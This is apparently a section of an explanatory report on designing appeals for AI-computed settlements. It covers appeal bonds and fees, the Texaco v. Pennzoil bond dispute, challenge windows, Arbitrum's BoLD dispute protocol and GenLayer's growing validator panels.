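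Appeals can also improve rulings that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, modelled an adjudicator who prefers an incorrect ruling, perhaps because of a private interest. Either side will appeal if the correction is worth more to it than the appeal costs.

Suppose A's correct share is 55, an appeal costs each side 2, and the adjudicator would like to give A only 45. A would appeal any share below 53, and the reviewer would then raise it to 55. The adjudicator therefore gives A 53, the lowest share A will accept. The ruling is within 2 units of the correct one, and nobody pays for an appeal.

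In this model, cheaper appeals are better. If the state paid the whole cost, the adjudicator would give A exactly 55, but if A had to pay a fee of 5 on top of its costs of 2, the adjudicator could give it as little as 48. So a fee that keeps out weak appeals also lets a biased adjudicator shortchange a party by more. A forfeitable bond does not, at least in the simple model, because a wronged party is sure to win and get its bond back. With a less reliable reviewer, wronged parties would sometimes lose the bond, but on average it would still cost them less than a fee of the same size.

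Shavell then relaxed several assumptions. If the adjudicator can't predict who will appeal, some appeals occur and may cost more than they are worth. If only one side can appeal, the adjudicator can favour that side without risking an appeal. If nobody can predict the reviewer's decision, the adjudicator aims for the average of the likely decisions, which may be wrong for the case at hand.

It is unclear whether an AI arbiter would respond to the threat of appeal. Shavell's adjudicator cares which ruling stands, but a program that applies a stated rule computes the same division whether or not anyone can appeal. The threat might still influence the people who build the system or sign its awards, if they lose business when awards are reversed.

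Shavell also compared appeals with random checks on adjudicators. He found that either could be better, but appeals have a cost advantage because random checks use resources even when the adjudicator behaves well. That advantage may be smaller with an AI arbiter, since rerunning it on a sample of old cases would presumably cost much less than having judges rehear them.

### Preliminary review

A tribunal can also offer a preliminary review, in which the appeals court looks briefly at a case and decides whether to hear it in full. In an example Shavell (2010) gives in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, a full appeal costs everyone involved $100,000 in total, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The review reveals whether the appellant's chance of success is 10% or 90%.

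Suppose the appellant starts with a 30% chance of success. A full appeal costs $100,000, which is more than its expected return of 30% of $250,000, or $75,000. But the preliminary review has a 25% chance of raising the chance of success to 90%, and an appeal would then be worth $225,000 − $100,000 = $125,000. The review is therefore worth 25% of $125,000, or $31,250, which exceeds its cost of $20,000.

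Repeating this calculation for other starting chances gives two thresholds. Below 23%, the loser should accept the ruling. Between 23% and 69%, it should ask for a preliminary review. Above 69%, it should go straight to a full appeal, because the review would probably only confirm what the loser already believes. Without the option of a preliminary review, the only threshold would be 40%.

Only the appellant knows its initial chance of winning, so Shavell would let it choose between a full appeal and a cheaper route that starts with a preliminary review. He knew of no legal system that offers this choice. He estimated that if three-quarters of US appellants took the cheaper route, full first-level appeals would fall from about 220,000 a year to about 85,000. The three-quarters figure and how well the preliminary review would predict results are both illustrative assumptions.

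Appellants won't always choose what is best for society, because they pay only their own costs. If the $100,000 cost of a full appeal consists of $40,000 for the appellant, $30,000 for the other side and $30,000 for the court, appealing is worthwhile for the appellant whenever the chance of success exceeds 16%. A fee equal to the $60,000 that others bear would raise that threshold to 40%. When Shavell wrote, the filing fee in US federal appeals courts was only $450, and about three-quarters of first-level appeals failed. Low fees may be one reason for the failures, but losers may also overrate their cases or want the delay.

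An AI reviewer could make preliminary review much cheaper. If preliminary review cost $1,000 instead of $20,000 and was equally informative, the thresholds in Shavell's example would move to about 11% and 89%, and most appeals worth considering would start with it. A cheap automated check might well be informative about a swapped number or an overlooked page, but much less informative about a false report.

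### What a bond secures

In the screening condition, the bond is a penalty for a failed appeal. Blockchain dispute systems such as Arbitrum and GenLayer use bonds this way, but courts usually use them for other purposes.

A cost bond covers expenses that an unsuccessful appellant may owe the other side, and it is often small. Under a West Virginia statute, for example, an appellant who does not obtain a stay has to guarantee only certain damages, costs and fees. The small bonds that some courts required of class-action objectors were cost bonds.

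A supersedeas bond is usually much larger because it secures the judgment itself during a stay, an order suspending the ruling while an appeal is pending. A defendant who owes $10 million and wants to keep the money during the appeal has to guarantee that the winner can still collect it afterwards.

The bond protects the winner but does little to screen appeals by merit. If the appeal fails, the appellant pays the judgment, which it owed anyway, plus the price of the guarantee. Jurisco's *Appeal Bond / Supersedeas Bond*, a page by a company that sells such guarantees, quotes 1% of the bond with collateral or 2% without, and says that defendants generally need collateral for the full amount. Appellants bear these costs whether their appeals are sound or hopeless, so the costs belong in *F* and not in (1 − *p*)*K*. If an award is wrongly inflated, the loser also needs a larger bond to challenge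 it safely.

### Texaco v. Pennzoil

In January 1984, the oil company Pennzoil reached what it considered a binding agreement to buy about three-sevenths of Getty Oil. Texaco then bought all of Getty at a higher price, and Pennzoil sued Texaco for inducing Getty to break the agreement. On November 19, 1985, a Houston jury awarded Pennzoil $10.53 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages.

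Texas law generally let a winner start seizing the loser's assets 30 days after the final judgment, unless the loser posted a bond for the judgment, interest and costs. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Texaco's bond would have come to more than $13 billion, which the company clearly could not post. Curriden and Shrake (2025), in *The 40-Year Legacy of Pennzoil v. Texaco*, quote one of Texaco's lawyers as saying that there was not enough bond capacity "in the entire world". Before Texaco had even appealed, its share price dropped, credit became harder to get, and suppliers refused to sell it crude oil on the usual terms.

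In the two-firm example, the loser used the threat of an appeal to pressure the winner. The Texas bond rule gave the leverage to the winner. Texaco could appeal without a bond, but Pennzoil could seize Texaco's assets in the meantime. In the opinion OpenJurist publishes as *Texaco Inc v. Pennzoil Company*, the federal appeals court described a financial crisis of "staggering proportions" that Texaco could not avoid under Texas law without Pennzoil's consent. Pennzoil could therefore demand a high price for that consent, even if the verdict was likely to be reversed on appeal.

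Texaco asked a federal court in New York for help, and on January 10, 1986, Judge Charles Brieant cut the bond to $1 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Judge Backs Texaco, Slashes Bond*, he called the larger bond "absurd" and thought Pennzoil's damages could not exceed $800 million, the difference between the values the two bids placed on Getty. Settlement talks had broken down that week, and according to the article, his ruling might revive them. Texaco was able to post the smaller bond by using stock in its Canadian unit as collateral, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texaco Posts Pennzoil Suit Appeal Bond*.

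In February 1987, a Texas appeals court upheld the award except for $2 billion of the punitive damages. On April 6, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling that had reduced the bond. It held that the federal courts should have left the matter to the Texas courts, and did not decide whether the Texas bond rule was fair. Texaco filed for bankruptcy within about a week. The Texas Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in November, and in December the companies settled for $3 billion.

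That price is hard to interpret. By then Texaco had lost its appeals in the Texas courts, yet it paid far less than the $8.53 billion in damages those courts had upheld. The bond rule had helped push Texaco into bankruptcy, but bankruptcy generally stops creditors from seizing assets, so it probably restored some of Texaco's bargaining power.

Cutler and Summers (1987), in *The Costs of Conflict Resolution and Financial Distress*, used share prices to estimate what the lawsuit between Pennzoil and Texaco cost the two companies. They estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market, measured how far the shares departed from that pattern after important news about the case, and multiplied the difference by the company's market value. Over seven court decisions, Texaco lost nearly $2.7 billion and Pennzoil gained only about $770 million. These amounts should have roughly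 matched if the lawsuit had only moved money from Texaco to Pennzoil. The difference of $1.9 billion was more than 12% of the companies' combined value.

Other claimants don't seem to account for the missing money. The government stood to gain perhaps $760 million in taxes, but Texaco's bondholders lost about $660 million, which roughly offsets that gain. Cutler and Summers calculated that legal and bankruptcy costs could explain at most about 30% of the loss. They suspected that much of the rest came from disruption to Texaco's business, including difficulty getting credit and distracted managers. The direct evidence for this is weak. It comes mainly from a statement Texaco filed with its bankruptcy petition, which some of the suppliers Texaco named disputed the next day.

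The published version of the study, *The Costs of Conflict Resolution and Financial Distress* (1988), put the joint loss at over $3 billion and found that Pennzoil's shareholders gained only one-sixth of what Texaco's lost. About two-thirds of the lost wealth came back when the companies settled, which suggests that investors had mostly been pricing in the costs of further conflict rather than damage that was already permanent.

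The study covers one dispute and can't separate the effect of the bond rule from that of the verdict. But it gives a reason to doubt that parties will settle whenever an appeal would waste money. Both companies' shares rose on news that a settlement was closer, and Cutler and Summers saw no sign that either side had important private information. Yet the companies took two years to agree. Cutler and Summers mention hostility between the executives and the possibility that Texaco's managers feared being sued by shareholders for settling, but they found neither explanation fully satisfying. Designers of an appeal system therefore can't rely on the parties to avoid the harm of a badly chosen bond by settling.

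### Caps on bonds

Texas has since changed its rule. *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 52.006* (Public.Law) requires the bond to cover compensatory damages, interest and costs, but not punitive damages. The bond can't exceed half of the debtor's net worth or $25 million, whichever is less, and the court must lower it further if it would probably cause the debtor substantial economic harm. Under the new rule, Texaco would have had to post at most $25 million, less than 0.2% of what the old rule required.

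Other states have chosen different limits. *Appeal Bond Reform*, a list by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for changes to civil litigation, gives Hawaii's cap as $25 million, or $1 million for small businesses. It gives Nebraska's as the lowest of the judgment, half of the appellant's net worth, and $50 million.

A cap on the bond shifts risk to the winner, who may have to wait through an appeal with security for only a fraction of the award. FindLaw's *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code* sets out a partial safeguard, under which a court can stop a debtor from transferring assets to avoid paying but can't interfere with the debtor's normal business. A debtor with a failing business could therefore still use up the money the winner hopes to collect.

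A cap's wording can also matter a great deal. Several related companies posted a single joint bond of $25 million in a dispute that reached the Texas Supreme Court. In May 2026, the court held 5–4 that the cap applies to each debtor separately, according to Carrington Coleman's *$25-Million Supersedeas Cap Applies Per Judgment Debtor, Not Per Judgment* (2026). The same question would arise if an AI arbiter ordered several firms to pay and they appealed together.

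These caps make sense for bonds that secure a judgment, but a cap on a penalty bond would bring back the problem with flat amounts. If the bond could not exceed 5, a fairly treated party with 100 at stake would expect to win 10 and forfeit only 4.5, so it would appeal.

### Parties that cannot pay

Fees and bonds can screen out parties with little money as well as those with weak cases. In the example without a gain from delay, a wronged party that must post a bond of 20 expects to win 7 and forfeit 6 on average, so the appeal is worth bringing. But the party must first find 20 units and accept a 30% chance of losing them all. A small firm may be unable to do this, while a rich one with a weaker case and more to gain from delay may post the bond easily. The market for guarantees can widen the gap. Jurisco says it can make exceptions to its collateral requirement for large public companies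 and insurers, so the richest parties may have to tie up the least money. Shavell acknowledged in 2010 that substantial fees conflict with the view that everyone should have access to appeals.

The simplest remedy is to keep the bond small, which is possible because a wide range of bonds works. If delay brings no gain, a bond of 2 already deters the fairly treated party, who would expect to win 1 and forfeit 1.8. The wronged party would expect to forfeit only 0.6. A bond of 20 would distinguish the two parties no better and would exclude many more people who can't raise the money. But if delay brings a gain of 6, the bond must be about 8 to deter the fairly treated party. Locking away the disputed machine during the appeal would remove that gain and let the tribunal cut the bond to 2, which would help a poor appellant more than a modest discount on the larger bond.

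Scaling the bond to the amount at stake keeps small appeals cheap, but an amount that is minor for one party may be most of what another owns. A tribunal can take wealth into account directly. *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 52.007* (Public.Law) lets a debtor worth less than $10 million offer alternative security if the usual amount would force it to sell much of the property its business needs.

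Waivers go further but remove the screening for those who receive them. If an appeal costs a party nothing, any chance of success makes it worth bringing. Waivers also give parties a reason to look poor, for example by bringing the dispute through a company with no assets. A tribunal could reduce both problems by requiring parties that can't post a bond to pass a preliminary review before they get a full appeal. The tribunal would pay for the review, but it would select these appeals by merit. Shavell suggested something similar for appellants with free lawyers, who have little reason to choose a preliminary review because it is cheaper. They might choose it if they could expect better representation after passing.

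Outside investors could also post the bond for a share of the winnings. With a bond of 2, a funder backing the wronged party expects to forfeit 0.6 and the expected recovery is 7, so the funder breaks even with a share of about 9%. With a bond of 20, it would need about 86%, leaving the appellant very little. The funder must also pay someone to assess the case, which doesn't get proportionally cheaper for smaller claims, so small disputes would probably attract few offers. A funder that backed many appeals could build a reputation that makes its threats credible, as professional objectors do.

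A fee refunded to appellants who win is a bond. It screens appeals better than an ordinary fee, but it doesn't help a party that can't raise the money in the first place.

A party appealing a computed bargain may not need cash, collateral or a funder to post a bond. The arbiter nearly always gives both parties a share, so it could use part of the appellant's share as the bond. If B appealed an award of 45 with a bond of 2 and lost, it would receive 43. Texaco could not have used this method, because a defendant ordered to pay has no award to draw on. A firm appealing a mistaken finding of no surplus could not use it either, because the arbiter would have awarded it nothing. But that error destroys the whole surplus, so the tribunal would have the most reason to let that firm appeal without a bond.

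## Deadlines, stays and the cost of delay

A tribunal that shortens the delay can ask for smaller bonds. A shorter delay also reduces the other side's losses, which may be heavy even when the appellant gains nothing from waiting.

### Three clocks

The length of an appeal depends on how long the loser has to file (the challenge window), how long the reviewer has to decide, and how many rounds the rules allow. A ruling that nobody challenges within the window becomes final. If the window is *w* days, each decision takes at most *d* days, and the rules allow *n* rounds, appeals can delay a settlement by at most *n*(*w* + *d*) days.

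If parties have ten days to file an appeal, the reviewer has 40 days to decide it, and only one round is allowed, appeals can delay a final result by at most 50 days. Halving the filing window reduces that maximum by only five days, while allowing two more rounds adds 100. If the reviewer has no deadline, the delay has no limit, however short the filing window is.

Under section 12 of the US Federal Arbitration Act, a party that wants a court to vacate, modify or correct an award must serve notice of its motion within three months after the award is filed or delivered, but the Act sets no deadline for the court's ruling. The losing party then generally has 30 days to go to a federal appeals court, which has no fixed deadline either. England's Arbitration Act 1996 normally allows only 28 days from the award to file a challenge, and it also sets no deadline for the court. The AAA's rules for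 correcting AI-led awards, by contrast, set a deadline for the arbitrator as well as the parties.

### Choosing a window

A longer window for appeals lets losing parties find more errors, but it also makes everyone wait longer before they can rely on the rulings that were right. A small model shows how to balance the two.

Suppose a ruling is wrong with probability *q*, and an uncorrected error destroys *L* units of value. Losers discover errors at a constant rate *r* per day, so a fraction e^(−*rw*) of the errors remains hidden when the window closes. Every settlement waits for the window to close, at a cost of *c* per day. The expected cost is

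*cw* + *qL*e^(−*rw*).

Extending the window by a day is worthwhile as long as the errors caught that day are worth more than *c*. The best window is therefore

*w* = (1/*r*) ln(*rqL*/*c*).

In the two-firm example, A lost 10 and B gained 6 from the delay, a net loss of 4. If the delay lasted 40 days, the net loss per day, *c*, is 0.1. Suppose one ruling in ten contains an error that would destroy 50 units, and *r* is 0.2, so losers find a little under a fifth of the remaining errors each day. The best window is then 5 × ln 10, or about 11.5 days, and losers find 90% of the errors in that time.

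| Window | Cost of waiting | Expected loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 days | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 11.5 days | 1.15 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 30 days | 3.0 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |

On these numbers, a three-month window would be worse than having no appeals. The three-month window in US arbitration does less harm, because the winner can usually ask a court to confirm and enforce the award before the window closes.

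The best window also depends on the kind of error. If losers spot swapped numbers at a rate of 2 per day, a little over two days is enough. If they uncover false reports at a rate of 0.01 per day, even the first day of waiting does more harm than good, so the best window for such errors is zero. It is better to let settlements take effect and reopen the few later found to rest on a lie. US federal courts similarly give a party up to a year to seek relief from a judgment because of fraud or newly discovered evidence, under Rule 60 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and the request doesn't suspend the judgment.

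The model uses a fixed rate of error discovery, so it overstates the benefit of long appeal windows. A party with 90 days to appeal may not open the file until day 80. Software that checks each settlement on the day it arrives would catch more errors than extending the window by several weeks.

### While the appeal is pending

The daily cost of waiting depends on what the parties must do in the meantime. If the tribunal grants a stay, the project is on hold and B keeps the machine. As before, A will then pay 8 to end even a hopeless appeal.

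Locking the machine away removes B's gain from delay but not A's loss. The tribunal can remove both by ordering the firms to perform at once and make any correction later if the appeal succeeds. B hands over the machine, work begins, and if B wins the appeal, A pays back 10 units with interest. *D* and *G* then both fall to zero in the formula for the payment. Since the two sides' legal costs are equal, only *pT*, the expected correction, remains.

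| While the appeal is pending | A's payment, hopeless appeal | A's payment, 30% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| B keeps the machine | 8 | 11 |
| A neutral party keeps the machine | 0 | 8 |
| B hands over the machine | 0 | 3 |

This works only if the parties can undo the performance. Suppose the settlement also requires B to show A a secret manufacturing process, and B appeals that requirement. If B wins, A will still know the process. Say a wrongful disclosure would do 20 units of irreparable damage and a stay would waste 4, as before. The stay is then worth granting if B's chance of success is above 20%. US courts weigh similar factors. Under the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Nken v. Holder*, a judge considers the applicant's chance of success and the irreparable harm it would suffer without a stay, along with the harm to others and the public interest.

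Payments can also be irreversible, if the winner spends the money and goes bankrupt. The tribunal can guard against this by making the winner post security for repayment, much as a loser posts a supersedeas bond to delay payment during an appeal. It is harder to protect a loser that would be ruined by having to perform immediately, as Texaco was threatened with ruin by Pennzoil's power to seize its assets.

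The parties can often carry out most of the settlement without risking any of this. B is asking for 10 of the 100 units, so each firm will end up with at least 45, whoever wins. The firms can start work, pay out those 90 units and leave the other 10 with a neutral party. At 5% a year, 40 days' interest on 10 units is about 0.05, so neither firm has much to gain or lose by waiting. Class-action settlements, by contrast, usually hold up the whole fund, even when an objector disputes only the lawyers' fees.

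Partial performance doesn't help when the parties dispute whether there should be a deal at all. It also gives B a reason to exaggerate its claim, because asking for 40 would tie up four times as much as asking for 10. A bond set as a percentage of the amount claimed would discourage that.

### Delay attacks on Arbitrum

Arbitrum has the most fully engineered way of dealing with delay. It is a network that processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to it. About once an hour, a participant posts a claim about everybody's new balances and backs it with a bond. Ethereum accepts the claim without redoing the work if nobody posts a rival claim within the challenge window. Users can move their money back to Ethereum only after it accepts the claim. If a false claim went unchallenged, an attacker could withdraw other people's money.

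When two claims conflict, the parties search for the step where they disagree. One side states what the balances were halfway through the computation, the other says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until a single step remains. Ethereum then runs that step to determine the winner. A dispute can cover up to 2^69 steps, which would take 69 halvings to reduce to one.

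Arbitrum's original system ran these disputes between two parties at a time. Each side had a clock that ran only during its turns. Each clock allowed one challenge period in total, roughly a week, so a match could last at most two periods. The system set deadlines for filing and deciding but did not fix the number of rounds.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could delay the result in a dispute system where each participant can play only one match at a time. The attacker enters *N* participants, one backing a false claim and the others backing the true one, and arranges for the false claimant to play the others first. They lose on purpose, as slowly as possible, while honest participants wait their turn. By posting *N* bonds, the attacker can delay the result by about 2*N* challenge periods. With ten bonds, the delay would be more than four months. Until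 BoLD replaced this system, Arbitrum guarded against the attack by admitting only a short list of reputable participants.

Running every match at once would have removed the queue, but each honest participant would have needed its own bond and had to play every attacker. None could have safely relied on another, because a stranger backing the true claim might be planning to lose. With *M* honest participants and *N* attackers, there would have been *M* × *N* matches.

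### How BoLD limits the delay

BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) requires each claim to commit to the entire history of the computation, not only the final balances. Someone who has posted a true history can then give only the correct answer at each halving. A confederate can stop responding but can't discredit the true claim, and any honest participant can take over where the confederate left off. One bond from an honest participant is enough, however many people join in.

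Disputes over all the rival claims run at the same time, and a timer counts how long each claim has gone without a rival. Alvarez and colleagues prove that the dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many false claims the attacker posts. They assume that at least one honest participant can afford to respond, and that nobody can block honest messages to Ethereum for more than a limited total time, about a week in practice.

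The challenge period is now about 6.4 days. The worst case is about 15 days, including the two-day grace period for Security Council intervention and the small margin for computation that Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* adds. Arbitrum's documentation warns that a last-minute challenge could add a week to the normal wait. But Shoup calculates in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that it would add only a few hours unless the attacker could also block honest messages, because the true claim would already have been credited with nearly a full period.

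The 6.4-day figure is partly an accident. According to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, Arbitrum's developers meant to allow seven days but measured the period in Ethereum blocks, assuming one block every 13 seconds. Ethereum later sped up to one every 12 seconds, which shortened the period. An AI arbiter's deadlines could shift in the same way if they count processing steps instead of days.

The window lasts seven days because an attacker might block a challenge. Finding an error takes far less time, since a computer can check a claim soon after it appears. L2BEAT, which rates the security of such networks, explains that if a majority of Ethereum's validators colluded to block challenges, the community would need about six days to notice and switch to a version of the chain that excludes those validators. The seventh day is for the dispute itself. L2BEAT has since accepted five days for networks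 at an intermediate stage of development, with one day for resisting bribery and four for recovering from network failures.

A small allowance at every step can also add up to a long delay. On chains that settle on Arbitrum instead of Ethereum, an outage can hold back each message for 24 hours. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives the example of a 50-move dispute that would take 50 days. The remedy is a shared allowance that shrinks with each unexpected delay, so that later moves get through sooner. An arbitration tribunal could likewise give each party one total allowance of extra time instead of considering each extension request separately.

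### Pricing a week's delay

On Arbitrum, a participant must post a bond of 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to make a top-level claim. Arbitrum derives the minimum bond from the cost of delay. In October 2024, users had about $3.4 billion on the network. If they had all wanted to withdraw at once and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, an extra week's delay would have cost them $3.27 million. The actual bond was worth about $9.2 million at the time.

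Estimates of the cost of delay depend heavily on who is waiting. Shoup estimated the cost of a 1.75-day delay, which an attacker could impose under a rival protocol, Dave, for a bond of 3 ETH. The delay would cost users over 200 ETH if everybody on Arbitrum were trying to withdraw, about 24 ETH for a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH, and only about 1.4 ETH in an ordinary week. The bond would therefore cover the cost in an ordinary week but fall far short in the other two cases. In return, the honest side's costs grow much more slowly under Dave as the attack gets larger.

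BoLD also requires smaller bonds during a dispute, 555 ETH for a closer examination and 79 ETH for the closest. They are meant to make an attack cost much more than the defence. An attacker who posts bonds at one level can force the honest side to post the same number at the level below. Each bond must therefore be about ten times the one below it to make the attacker pay ten times the defender's marginal cost.

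Arbitrum aims for a ratio of 10 to 1 and presents it as achieved in its FAQ. But its economic analysis puts the deployed ratio at 6.46 to 1, assuming very high transaction fees. The bonds of 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH fit the lower figure, since each is about 6.5 to 7 times the next. A higher ratio would make it harder for honest participants to take part. At 1,000 to 1, opening a challenge would require about a million ETH, then worth $2.56 billion.

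Honest participants get their bonds back and share 1% of the confiscated money. Most of the rest goes to Arbitrum's treasury. Giving forfeited bonds to the winner makes sense between two known firms, but anyone can take part in Arbitrum anonymously. If winners received the forfeited bonds there, an attacker could back both the false claim and the true one, win back much of the bond it lost, and so cause a delay at very little cost.

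### Bribing the clerk

A challenge can't correct anything if it never reaches the reviewer. On Ethereum, whoever assembles a block decides which messages go into it, and an attacker could pay them to leave the honest side's messages out.

Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, model this as a series of auctions. The defender has to get *N* messages through in a window of *T* blocks. For each block, it offers a payment to include its next message. The attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the message out. The defender's best plan is to divide its budget *D* equally among its *N* messages. To win, the attacker must match that offer in *T* − *N* + 1 blocks, so it needs a budget of at least

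*D*(*T* − *N* + 1)/*N*.

For BoLD, *T* is about 50,000 and *N* is at most about 60, so the attacker has to spend over 800 times as much as the defender. Against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what it could steal, a defender with about $12 million could still get all 60 messages through. The defender would need only $5.6 million if 2% of block builders followed Ethereum's default rules, because the attacker would have to fill those builders' entire blocks to keep a message out. If any one of 20 builders could include the message, the defender would need less than $1 million.

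Under the formula, the defender needs more money if the window is shorter. With one day instead of seven, *T* is 7,200 and the defender needs about $84 million. Cutting the required messages from 60 to 10 would reduce this to about $14 million, so a designer who wants a short window should ask the appellant for few filings.

These results are theoretical, and three of the four researchers work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum. The model assumes that block builders care only about the current block, and it leaves out attackers who open several disputes at once. In arbitration, the nearest equivalent to bribing a block builder may be slowly releasing documents that the appellant needs. A tribunal can suspend the appellant's deadline until the documents arrive, but an automatic system might not be designed to do this.

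### Where there is no single correct answer

Some networks are trying to shorten the wait. In August 2026, Arbitrum described plans to confirm claims with zero-knowledge proofs, which are short mathematical certificates that a computation was done correctly. The proofs would cut the wait from days to hours, and BoLD would remain available if no proof arrived. This would still require trusting the software that checks the proofs. In October, Arbitrum's Security Council added a safeguard to BoLD for cases in which one proof leads it to accept two contradictory answers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Arbitrum’s ARB Extends Weekly Slide After Security Council Takes Emergency Action*.

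All these methods rely on the computation having one correct answer. The same transactions always produce the same balances, so an honest participant with enough time and money can't lose. A bargain computed by a stated rule also has one correct answer once the reports are in. If the arbiter swapped two outside options, a protocol like BoLD would find the faulty step. But it would also confirm a settlement based on B's invented client, because only the input is false and every later step is correct.

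If the arbiter uses its own judgment to divide the surplus, a second run may give a different split. Its operator could keep the model and any random choices the same so that the runs match. A match would show that the model produced the ruling, but it would be little evidence that the ruling was fair. GenLayer, a blockchain whose AI validators rule on questions of judgment, also has a finality window, but an appeal there leads to more opinions rather than a proof.

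BoLD's bonds are a poor model for appeals that honest parties can lose. BoLD can confiscate a loser's whole bond because honest participants with working software don't lose. A firm with a sound complaint about a bargain might lose three appeals in ten, so the tribunal has to set the firm's bond by the screening condition and keep it much smaller.

BoLD's treatment of time is easier to copy. If eleven firms can each appeal a settlement, the tribunal can require them to file in the same window, hear the appeals together and give each firm a fixed total time for its submissions. If the reviewer also has a deadline, ten hopeless appeals would then delay the project little more than one would.

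## Appeals heard by the same model, other models or people

Because an AI arbiter's judgment can vary between runs, the losing party can hope for a better result from a second hearing even if the first was sound. The mistakes that hearing can correct depend on how it differs from the first. A new run of the same model on the same file can correct a chance error, such as overlooking a page, but tends to repeat any mistake the model makes regularly. A different model may avoid that mistake if it doesn't have the same weakness. If party B invented a rival client, exposing the lie still takes new evidence. A person can also review the ruling, but usually takes longer and may have a different idea of what a right answer is.

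### Running the arbiter again

Suppose the right division is 55 for A and 45 for B. B's share varies between runs of the arbiter in a bell curve around 45 with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of runs give B between 40 and 50. If B may ask for more runs and keep the best one, its expected share rises with every run.

| Runs B can choose from | B's expected share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
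| 2 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 49.2 |
| 5 | 50.8 |

None of the extra runs corrects an error. B takes nearly 6 units from A by choosing among five of them, without saying anything false.

A stricter rule would make the second run replace the first, even if it is worse for B. B would then appeal only after a draw below 45, which happens half the time. The draws B keeps average about 49 and the new ones average 45, so B's overall average is about 47. If A can appeal too, one of them will want to appeal almost every ruling, since any draw that is bad for one is good for the other. B's average then returns to 45, the same as with a single hearing, but the parties have to wait for two.

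The cost of an appeal partly protects courts against this, but rerunning a program may cost almost nothing. If B had to pay 5 units to appeal, it would appeal only draws below 40, about one in six, and its expected gain after the fee would fall from 2 units to about 0.4. But the fee would also stop anyone with a genuine complaint worth less than 5 units.

### Taking the luck out of a second run

The operator can instead make the runs match by fixing the seed, the starting number from which a program usually derives its random choices. B then has nothing to gain from a second run. But the same model can still give different outputs on different hardware. Gensyn, a network that uses AI models to settle prediction markets, has built software to prevent this. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, the software gives identical results on any supported hardware and issues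 a receipt that lets anyone rerun a decision.

If B knows the seed before submitting its report, B can privately run the arbiter on several wordings of the same facts and submit the most profitable one. If each rewording worked like a fresh draw, five wordings would again be worth 50.8. The operator should therefore draw the seed after the reports close, by a method that neither party controls. Even then, a fixed seed keeps unlucky draws as well as lucky ones, so a party whose one draw came out at 38 has to accept it.

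Taking the median of many runs greatly reduces this gain. The median of 25 runs has a standard deviation of about 1.25, so choosing the better of two such medians would gain B only 0.7 units, compared with 2.8 for two single runs. With 101 runs, the gain would be about 0.35. Where runs take little compute, using the median seems clearly better than using a single run.

But a median keeps any mistake that most runs share. If 20 of the 25 runs overlook B's cost estimate, the median will reflect that error. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured how closely repeated runs of one model go right and wrong together, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), and found values from 0.53 to 0.97. When a model tends to give one particular wrong answer, more runs only make that answer look more certain.

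A tribunal can also refuse a second run unless the appellant first points to a specific error, such as a page of the file that the arbiter's reasons contradict. A party could then not appeal merely because random variation between runs may have gone against it. This rule works only if the arbiter's reasons are detailed enough to check and match how it reached the number, and that match is hard to guarantee with a language model.

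### GenLayer's growing panels

GenLayer adds more validators at each appeal. Validators are computers that each run an AI model chosen by their operator. One of them, the leader, proposes an answer to a question that ordinary code can't settle, and the others work out their own answers and vote. If a majority agrees, GenLayer accepts the result and opens a finality window, during which anyone can appeal, not only the parties.

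According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the appellant posts a bond, and new validators decide whether the result needs another look. If not, the result stands and the appellant may lose the bond. If so, a new leader answers the question, and the old and new validators vote on that answer. An appellant who turns out to be right gets a reward. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators, until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part.

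The article *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* gives GenLayer's panel sizes as 5, 11, 23, 47, 95 and so on.

The same article traces the design to the jury theorem, a 1785 result about majority votes. By January 2026, GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury* put the upper limit at 1,000 validators, which would take eight appeals to reach at that rate.

The post announced a trial network that would run no production applications. GenLayer would erase the network's history from time to time, and the team was still finishing the system of rewards and penalties. The panel sizes and payments are therefore best read as a design under test.

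The vote on whether to reopen a case is a sensible guard against shopping for a better re-run, because B can't get a new draw unless other validators doubt the result. How much a larger panel can correct depends on who sits on it. On GenLayer's appeals page, new validators join the original ones, but elsewhere GenLayer describes a fresh, larger set. If five original validators all voted for a wrong answer and don't change their votes, six newcomers must all vote the other way to correct it. If each newcomer is right 80% of the time, independently of the rest, that happens in only 26% of cases. A wholly new panel of 11 with the same accuracy would get the answer right about 99% of the time.

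A successful appeal sends the case back to the start, according to GenLayer's *Transaction execution*, and other rulings may depend on the old result. A user can pay for all validators to vote at once and skip the appeal window. But GenLayer's *Finality* says the network will recompute even that ruling if an earlier one that is still open to appeal is reversed.

GenLayer pays validators who vote with the majority and penalises the rest, so a validator profits most by voting the way it expects the others to vote. For a large appeal, GenLayer expects validators to use their most powerful model because it is the most likely to agree with the majority. If they all choose the same model, a panel of 1,000 validators may amount to little more than one model run 1,000 times. To prevent this, GenLayer has considered rewarding validators who use the least-used models, and it planned to measure on the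 trial network how much the models' errors overlap.

### Whether a larger panel is more accurate

GenLayer cites Condorcet's jury theorem in support of its design. If each judge is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and the judges err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. With such judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time on a panel of 5 and about 99% of the time on a panel of 11.

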